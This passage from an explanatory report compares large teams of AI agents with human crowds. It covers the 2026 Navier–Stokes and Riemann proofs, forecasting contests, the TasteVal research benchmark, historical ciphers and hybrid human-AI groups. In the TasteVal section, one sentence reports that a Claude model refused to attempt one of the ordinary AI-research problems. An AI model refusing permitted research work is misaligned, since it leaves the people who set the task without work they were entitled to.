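Teams also did better in two longer projects. In one, agents wrote programs to pack odd-shaped pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. Teams of four running Opus 4.6 scored 0.922, while the best solo run scored 0.893. The previous record, 0.894, also came from a team of four agents. In the other project, teams of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents spent 96 hours shrinking a program that had to recognise at least 99.4 percent of a set of handwritten digits. The best team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the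 best independent agent and 2,461 for the smallest version by a human. Both results improve on what people had achieved, but the problems were narrow, and a computer could check every attempt within minutes or hours.

Even the LP85 result leaves open whether a single agent could solve it. Each solo agent had one allowance of actions, while a team of five had five. A solo agent with all five might have got further, although solo agents hardly improved when Wang and colleagues ran them for twice as long. A better model can also get past the limit, and Park and colleagues say that GPT-6 Astra now succeeds easily at ARC-AGI-3.

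Teams of agents can sometimes make up for a weaker model at the same cost. On Carleson Formalization, one agent running GPT-5.6 Sol beat one team of ten agents running the much smaller Qwen model. But a Qwen team cost no more than one or two Sol agents. For the price of five Sol agents, eight Qwen teams scored 52.0, compared with 47.9 for Sol. Wang and colleagues made the same comparison on eight tasks, and the Qwen teams won on four.

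## What many agents contributed to the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs

In the autumn of 2026, AI models helped settle two of the most famous open problems in mathematics. One proof came from about 10,000 connected agents, the closest anyone has come to the thought experiment of a billion people sharing what they learn. A single mathematician working with a model produced the other.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The open question was whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions to reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

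On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a fluid's speed can grow without limit if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin shape. The vortex speeds up as it shrinks, but its total energy stays finite.

### How OpenAI ran the search

The work began on 1 September, when OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. They assigned all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones to agents that ran a new, unreleased model. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. For Navier–Stokes, the researchers asked some groups to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove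 that they can break down, so they didn't have to guess the answer in advance.

One of the easier problems was the same question for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents worked on it together for about 50 hours and proved that such a fluid can break down even without an outside force. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the best insights from each group and pass them to the other groups.

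The group that found the proof had received this kind of help. It had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

The agents could talk within a group, but people decided when ideas should pass between groups, so the agents didn't all know what the others knew. The partly connected groups in the totem game similarly explored separately before they shared. OpenAI reported no run in which all the agents could talk to each other, so we can't tell whether keeping them apart helped.

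### Three seconds of work for a billion people

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 agent-hours. A billion people would work that many hours in about three seconds. The true number of agent-hours may be lower, since OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes only after the Euler result. If the Euler agents started at the beginning, the big group could have run at full size for only about 38 hours.

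An agent writes much more text in an hour than a person does. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens over the 88 hours, or 13 million each. Each agent therefore averaged 31 words per second, about 12 times as fast as a narrator reads aloud. In *Noam Brown*, an interview with the OpenAI researcher, Patel (2026) estimated that one person thinking full-time would need 4,000 years to produce as many tokens as all the agents did. At that rate, a billion people would need about half a minute.

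Nobody could solve the problem in half a minute, which is barely long enough to read it. Many steps in a proof depend on earlier ones, and most of the billion people wouldn't have the training to help. The token count also exaggerates how much human thinking the agents replaced, because mathematicians don't write the equivalent of a hundred books before they have an idea, and much of their thinking isn't in words.

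Each agent sent about 270 messages while working on Navier–Stokes, or only three an hour, for a total of 2.7 million. The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens, the length of a short book, for every message they sent. If a typical message was 250 words long, messages made up less than 1 percent of what they wrote. They evidently did most of their work separately and reported to each other now and then, unlike the Polymath mathematicians, who posted their unfinished thoughts for everyone to read.

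A short message can still be very useful, for example if it stops a hundred agents from pursuing an idea that can't work. But the 10,000 agents probably didn't all read every message, since each would have had to read about 900 million tokens, roughly 70 times as many as it wrote. OpenAI hasn't published which agents read which messages, so we don't know how many agents a typical discovery reached.

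### How much the number of agents mattered

Brown thinks the proof came mainly from the strength of the underlying model, not from the agents' cooperation. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, according to Understanding AI. He also said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and suggested that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI never tried a smaller group for comparison, because running thousands of agents is so expensive.

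Sébastien Bubeck, who led the effort, put the cost of computing at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems together would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

A percentage of credit is hard to interpret when a result needs several things at once. Suppose no weaker model could have found the proof, but a single copy of this one would have taken years. Then OpenAI needed both the model and the many copies to get a proof that week. Brown gave Patel a similar explanation. He said that models do better when they think for longer, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer, so developers have many agents think in parallel. He said this is less efficient than one long train of thought because no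 agent has the whole context.

Ord's estimates of the parallelisation exponent λ give a rough idea of the time saved. If λ is between 0.5 and 0.7, then 10,000 agents would be 100 to 630 times as fast as one, so a single agent would have needed between one and six years. A thousand agents would have needed 12 to 18 days, whereas 10,000 took less than four. But Ord's figures are for an earlier model, and nobody has measured λ in groups this large.

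Other results support Brown's view that the model mattered more. The Euler proof took about 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1 percent of the Navier–Stokes total. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimates that computing cost an average of $110 for each of nine other solved problems, compared with $2.7 million for the Navier–Stokes search. These estimates are very uncertain because AI companies release little data. Binder also counts 32 of the 100 most-studied open problems in mathematics as solved within six months, while the previous record for a whole year was four. If those nine problems are at all typical, a strong enough model can solve many open problems without a huge search, though that doesn't show that a few agents could have solved Navier–Stokes.

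### Two core ideas from sixty agents

OpenAI hasn't said what each of its 10,000 agents contributed. Anthropic has published a much fuller account of a smaller search, which concerned the Riemann hypothesis.

The Riemann zeta function equals zero at infinitely many points, and these zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line, which would mean the primes are spread about as evenly as possible.

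In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to attempt a proof. It failed, but Anthropic reports that it raised the share of zeros proved to lie on the line from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent. In the session that succeeded, one copy of Claude acted as coordinator and launched 60 others, two of which the employee interrupted before they ran. Each worked alone from a written brief and couldn't see the other agents. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from the logs, sorts them by what they turned out to be for:

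| Contribution | Agents |
|---|---|
| Core ideas of the proof | 2 |
| Attempts that failed or went unused | 30 |
| Work that helped the paper but not the proof | 6 |
| Other results and tools | 7 |
| Checking other agents' claims | 13 |
| Writing the paper and searching the literature | 2 |

The two agents with the core ideas had help from others. Another agent had tried to construct an object that would have settled the Riemann hypothesis, and found an obstacle. Twelve hours later, the coordinator realised that the obstacle might be useful and asked a new agent to exploit it. That agent showed that the plan couldn't work, but then reversed the idea and proved that at least half of the zeros lie on the line. The coordinator asked another agent to improve on this, and it raised the proportion to two thirds. Meanwhile, one of the checkers found a gap in the first argument and suggested the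 repair.

These steps had to happen in order, so launching 6,000 agents at the start wouldn't have made the last one possible immediately. More agents might have found the obstacle sooner, or found a different route. But an earlier session had used about 1,000 short-lived agents, and nothing they produced went into the proof. They left only a list of ideas, which the coordinator used to avoid repeating them. The later agents worked on each idea in much more depth, which seems to have mattered more than their number.

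### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a wider family of functions.

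Alpöge chose the direction. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which settled a comparable question in an easier setting. Stepanov's proof used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a long chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that he was not yet an expert in the parts it supplied.

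His search also drew on work by a rival, OpenAI. The newsletter thezvi reports that the timeline in his announcement starts with a result related to Stepanov's method that OpenAI published on 6 October. On the same day, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians regarded as a step toward the full hypothesis. So the two competing companies were, in effect, pooling some of what their models found.

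Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Hindustan Times reports that two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day.

Neither the announcement nor the press coverage gives the number of agents. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* adds that Alpöge didn't say which version of Claude he used, and Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that he hasn't disclosed the computing power either. The length of the code is weak evidence of how many agents there were. At ten tokens per line, the code comes to 170 million tokens, which one agent could write in about seven weeks at the speed of the Navier–Stokes agents. The search and the failed drafts presumably took far more tokens.

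The Riemann proof is therefore not good evidence that one person and one copy of a model can do as well as 10,000 agents, because it may also have involved thousands of agents. The clearest difference between the two cases is how closely people steered the work. At OpenAI, researchers chose which problem to concentrate on and passed insights between groups, while Alpöge chose the mathematical approach himself. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, compared him to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse.

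OpenAI's agents had also attempted the Riemann hypothesis in September, as one of the open Millennium problems, and the company reported no proof. That is only weak evidence that using many agents wasn't enough, since the researchers soon moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes.

After OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Peter Woit argued in *A Modest Proposal* that anyone who proves a result with AI agents should publish how they did it, including the prompts, just as experimental scientists publish their methods. If companies did this, outsiders could start to work out how much the number of agents matters.

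### The work that people had already done

People had worked on both problems for generations, but rarely in large numbers or with much coordination. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that the Navier–Stokes equations have weak solutions, which may stop being smooth. In 2013, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer simulations to find a likely breakdown of the Euler equations in a cylinder of fluid whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions. Most specialists then used similar computer-based methods.

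Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his doctoral adviser, Diego Córdoba, instead looked for an outside force that would make a fluid break down, an approach known as forcing. According to Quanta Magazine, they combined an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution by itself, that together produced the breakdown. The force needed for each layer was smooth, but the combined force was not, and the Millennium problem requires a smooth one. By 2023, they had found a breakdown in a version of the Euler equations with a rough force.

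The proof that OpenAI's agents found relies heavily on this method, so they didn't have to invent the whole approach. The remaining step was to make the force smooth, which was hard enough that nobody had managed it for Navier–Stokes.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, were using the same method with help from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Their progress was slow for most of a year, but in August they proved that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. According to Scientific American, Bubeck said OpenAI's Euler proof used entirely different means, while its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it.

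In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster went further than OpenAI with a 79-page paper on a Navier–Stokes breakdown that needs no outside force. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that they had not yet released a numerical calculation that the argument depends on. The two specialists, working with AI models, had kept up with a search by 10,000 agents, though nobody has reported how many agents the pair used.

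Several of these results combined ideas that had already been published separately. Claude's result on the zeros combined a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri with recent work by one mathematician and by a separate group of four. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof used many things people had "toyed with" but never put together. A billion people who instantly learned everything from each other would presumably have noticed some of these combinations too. To that extent, the AI models succeeded by overcoming a weakness in how mathematicians share knowledge. This explanation may not cover the full Riemann proof, which Keating thought used "completely different ingredients".

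The race between companies may lead people to share less of their work. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* argues that if everyone responded to rumours of progress as OpenAI did, mathematicians would have to hide promising work until they had finished it.

### Why mathematics suits large searches

A thousand agents can produce far more mathematical claims than people can check by hand. If the agents write their proofs in Lean, a computer can check them, so the agents can rely on each other's results without reading the proofs.

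Anthropic describes how this helped Claude agents write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The software kept a map of which statements depended on which. An agent could choose a statement and prove it while others worked on other statements. An agent working on a later step that used the result needed only the statement, which might be a few lines long, rather than the whole proof. This greatly reduces how much agents have to communicate.

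In OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes search, however, Lean appears only after the agents had found the proof. It gave people confidence in the result, but there is no sign that it guided the agents. In the August search for zeros, too, other copies of Claude checked the work before anyone had a Lean version. Machine checking may therefore have helped more to confirm these proofs than to find them. It can also be expensive. Binder estimates that writing a solution in Lean cost $940 on average, more than eight times the average cost of finding one, although the two averages cover different sets of problems.

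Lean also can't check whether a formal statement matches the original problem, so someone has to compare the two. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code still solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

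A proof can be correct without anyone understanding it. Claude's written version of the Riemann proof was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge chose not to release it. Reading it would take four years of full-time work at two minutes a page. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the Lean code, said that mathematicians know the proof is correct but "don't know what the proof is". That would be a serious shortcoming for a billion people trying to learn from each other.

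Mathematics also suits AI agents because they can do nearly all of it by thinking. According to 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, a Chinese report on Patel's interview, Brown contrasted this with AI research, where people have to train models and wait for the results before deciding what to try next. Outside mathematics, large searches should work best on tasks that a computer can score quickly, such as making a program faster. They should help much less in medicine. A million agents could propose a million drugs in a day, but testing each on a thousand people would take a billion volunteers and several years.

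Understanding AI also suggests that the models' ability to solve the hardest problems in mathematics might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that the same models could still struggle to plan a wedding. Somebody would have to tell the agents what the couple want and which relatives refuse to sit together, because they can't work that out by thinking, however many of them run in parallel.

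## Human crowds and AI systems tested on the same questions

People and AI systems had different amounts of time to work on the 2026 proofs, and the AI built on what people had already done, so the proofs weren't a contest between them. Forecasting allows a fairer test because people and AI systems can predict the same event on the same day, when neither can look up the answer. Their predictions can then be compared with the outcome.

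### How a crowd forecast works

A crowd forecast can combine the probabilities given by individual forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus takes the median for yes-or-no questions and an average for questions about quantities. In a prediction market, people bet money on outcomes, and the price serves as the crowd's forecast.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 50, 80 and 95 percent, and it happens. They score 0.25, 0.04 and 0.0025. The median forecast, 80 percent, scores 0.04. The average forecast, 75 percent, scores 0.0625, which is better than the three people's average score of 0.0975.

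Because the errors are squared, the average forecast can never do worse than the average forecaster, though it can easily do worse than the best one, as it does here.

ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty and converts them to a scale of 0 to 100 with the formula (1 − √Brier) × 100. An uninformed guess scores 50 and a perfect forecast scores 100, according to Epoch AI.

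### AI against superforecasters

In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues compared the median forecast of twelve language models with a crowd of 925 people on 31 questions and found no significant difference in accuracy. With so few questions, the study could have detected only a large difference. Critics have also questioned its safeguards against leaked answers, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research.

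ForecastBench asks only about future events to avoid leaked answers. It compares AI systems with the general public and with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. In a 2015 study described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days away.

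On ForecastBench, AI systems have overtaken the public, whose median forecast fell from second place to 22nd by October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Superforecasters were still ahead of the best AI in April 2026, with a Brier score of 0.039 on questions from prediction platforms, compared with 0.059 for the AI (lower is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

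Three months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The best one, built by Cassi AI, ranked above that median on the platform questions, which often concern one-off events. Cassi's system is itself a small group of AI models. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model evaluate their reasoning.

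In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024. The AI systems keep improving and now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions about weather, sports and finance reward access to data, and that if enough systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

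The objections are sound, even though the company has an interest in the result. *The copier line* reports that the superforecasters' score on platform questions rests on only 57 questions. But in the early July results, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on the automatically generated questions, and luck is a poor explanation for that. The old baseline also has one advantage for comparing AI systems with unaided people, because AI could help forecasters much less in 2024 than it can now.

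Market prices are a harder test, because they combine the views of everyone who trades. *The copier line* compared forecasts from 572 ForecastBench entries with the market price. It found 442 entries significantly worse and, after correcting for the number of comparisons, none significantly better. The entries span 33 rounds and include many outdated models, so the lack of any significantly better entry matters more than the number of worse ones. AI companies may still beat the market when they can choose their bets. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch had gained 6 percent since June by betting on the prediction market Kalshi where its AI's forecasts differed from the price.

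### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus compares current human forecasters with current AI. It combines the forecasts of ten of its best human forecasters, called Pros, and those of the ten best bots from a larger tournament. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better:

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
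|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the latest result, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the Pros' lead was tiny compared with how much scores varied from question to question, so either team might really be better.

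In the spring, nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, but the ninth did so only narrowly, averaging 20.57 points per question to the best bot's 20.49. By summer, Pros held six of the top ten individual places.

Pooling forecasts helped the bots most in small teams. In Metaculus's spring analysis, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, according to Wilson. A median gives the 200th-best bot as much influence as the best one, and the weaker bots evidently added more error than information.

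*AI forecasting in 2026* notes that human forecasters, including Pros, use language models, so the Pros weren't a purely human team either. A team of ten people without AI might have lost.

Bots took first, second and fifth place in a less controlled contest, the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, told reporters he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the people who enter aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company, compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches.

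AI has a much clearer advantage in speed. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can take a week and cost over $10,000, while one from FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars, which makes it about a thousand times as fast. The saved time also allows more thorough work. Telling the Future reports that, for one question, an AI agent read election results in Amharic from official Ethiopian documents.

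The contests mostly cover events a few months away. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic thinks that people are still better at predicting events several years away, though AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a proper test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts also consider AI worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. A billion people trying to solve a problem would need to answer many such questions to decide what to do next.

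### AI against the best of several experts

Unlike forecasters, who only predict what will happen, researchers have to choose experiments and learn from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight new problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. The person or model being tested described each experiment in words, and a separate AI model wrote the code, ran it and reported the results, so programming skill mattered less. Each attempt could use one graphics chip for up to 40 hours.

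The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. They measured how much computing a model needed to reach the same score. If the expert used 40 hours of chip time and the model used 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. It refused to attempt one problem, but leaving that problem out for everyone hardly changed the result.

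This is an impressive result against individuals, but the 24 experts worked separately, so they couldn't learn from each other's failed experiments or combine one person's data with another's training method. Only about three experts tried each problem, so the standard is the best of about three attempts rather than 24. If results follow a normal distribution, the best of three averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 24 averages 1.95. A team of experts who planned their experiments together might have done better still, but nobody tested one.

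The model worked alone too, and its figure is an average over repeated runs rather than its best attempt. So *TasteVal* compares a typical run by one AI agent with a good attempt by one person. The test problems also give quick feedback, which Jaffe and Sherburn say may make AI look closer to automating research than it is.

They also found that speed and final quality improved at different rates. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency in reaching an expert's result had doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of how much computing they used, had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

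### Ciphers that had waited for centuries

A public list of unsolved historical ciphers provided an unplanned comparison in the autumn of 2026. Satoshi Tomokiyo, the Japanese patent engineer who keeps the list, told AFP in October that people using AI had cracked most of the ciphers since mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*.

GPT-6 Astra deciphered a letter from 1809 that told one of Napoleon's generals where the French and allied armies were. Carter Church, an engineer who had never tried to break a historical cipher, gave the model a poor scan with about 1,300 symbols. The model transcribed them, searched the web and found a partial key catalogued by the historian Daniel Tant. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* reports that the key covered 33 symbols, about a third of the letter, and that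 nobody had connected it with the letter before. The model then worked out the rest. It ran for the often-quoted six hours, while Church's part took a few evenings, according to Geo.tv's *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026).

Everyone had equal access to the ciphers, and the sudden run of solutions followed the release of better models, so AI very probably made the difference. It is much less clear how hard people had tried before. Church told AFP that historians have more important problems to solve, so many ciphers "often sit unattended". The efforts of a few hobbyists with limited time are weak evidence of what a large, well-organised crowd could do. Solving the Napoleonic letter required connecting two documents that were already public, which people who shared all their knowledge might have done quickly.

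The list also favours AI because it leaves out every cipher that people have already solved. It can include problems that AI solves and people didn't, but not the reverse. People also still chose which ciphers to try. Church looked for one that would show off the model, and said that checking a solution was harder than producing one. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because AI has too little related material to use.

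### Contests in producing ideas

Unlike forecasts and ciphers, many problems have no single right answer and need a range of promising ideas. In a 2024 study, Léonard Boussioux and colleagues held a contest for business ideas that would reduce waste. They compared entries from a human crowd with ideas they produced by prompting GPT-4. The 300 people who judged the ideas had no specialised help from the researchers. The human ideas were more novel, both on average and when only the most unusual ideas were compared. The AI-assisted ideas scored higher for overall quality and for financial and environmental value.

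Chenglei Si and colleagues found the opposite about novelty that year, in a study where over a hundred language-technology researchers wrote or reviewed research proposals. The reviewers rated an AI model's ideas as more novel than the experts'. But when the model generated 4,000 raw ideas, only about 200 were distinct. In a follow-up, researchers carried out some of the proposals, and ratings fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones.

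The models in both studies are now old, so the quality comparisons probably understate what AI can do. The lack of variety has probably persisted, since newer models still usually compare time to a river. A human crowd's clearest advantage in such a contest may be that its thousandth idea is less likely to repeat an earlier one.

### People connected by AI

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist, thinks AI should connect people instead of replacing them. In an article for VentureBeat, he argues that "collective superintelligence" would be a safer route to superintelligence because human values would be part of it at every level. He founded Unanimous AI to develop the technology, so he has a commercial interest in it.

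Conversations work best among four to seven people, so his method uses software to divide a crowd into groups of about five and add an AI agent to each. The agent summarises its group's discussion and presents the summary to a neighbouring group, as a participant would. Good arguments can then spread through the crowd without anyone having to follow hundreds of conversations.

In one test, 240 people guessed how many gumballs were in a jar that held 659:

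| Method | Error, in gumballs |
|---|---|
| Average individual | 361 |
| ChatGPT, one estimate | 279 |
| Average of the 240 guesses | 163 |
| The same people in connected groups | 82 |

If the 240 guesses had been independent, their average should have been off by about 23 gumballs. It was off by 163, about the error expected from five independent guessers, so most people must have been wrong in the same direction. By the same rough calculation, the connected groups did as well as about 19 independent guessers.

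But this was one jar, and a crowd can get close to one number by luck. The people had also guessed once before they discussed it, so some of the improvement could have come from guessing a second time. The AI result was a single estimate by a model that is now far out of date.

Rosenberg and colleagues also published a test using a standard set of visual IQ puzzles. People working alone solved about 46 percent, while groups of about 35 connected by AI solved 80.5 percent. This is better evidence because it covers many questions. But a group of 35 should beat an average individual on such puzzles even with a simple vote, so the result doesn't show that the AI links were necessary. The test also didn't include a current AI system for comparison.

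### Groups that include both

If people and AI make different mistakes, a mixed group could outperform either alone. Hemmatian and colleagues cite a definition of hybrid intelligence that requires this, and also requires people and AI to keep learning from each other. Many studies use an easier test, which is whether AI improves people's performance. For example, *AI forecasting in 2026* reports an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made human forecasts 24 to 28 percent more accurate. To meet the definition, people using the assistant would also have to outperform the AI working alone.

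A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better, presumably because people overruled good advice. Mixed groups did worst at making decisions and showed more promise at creating things such as text. As AI improves, people may therefore hold it back on more tasks unless they learn when to defer to it.

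People and AI systems can pool their answers without having to persuade each other. In 2025, Nikolas Zöller and colleagues used a formula to combine physicians' lists of diagnoses for 2,133 written cases with those of five language models. The mixed groups beat the physicians alone and the models alone, because each side was often right when the other was wrong.

When people and AI interact, the result can also depend on what people believe about their partners. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe an experiment with a repeated game in which each player is tempted to cheat but both do better if they cooperate. Bots were better than people at getting their human partners to cooperate, but the advantage disappeared when the partners learned they were playing with a bot.
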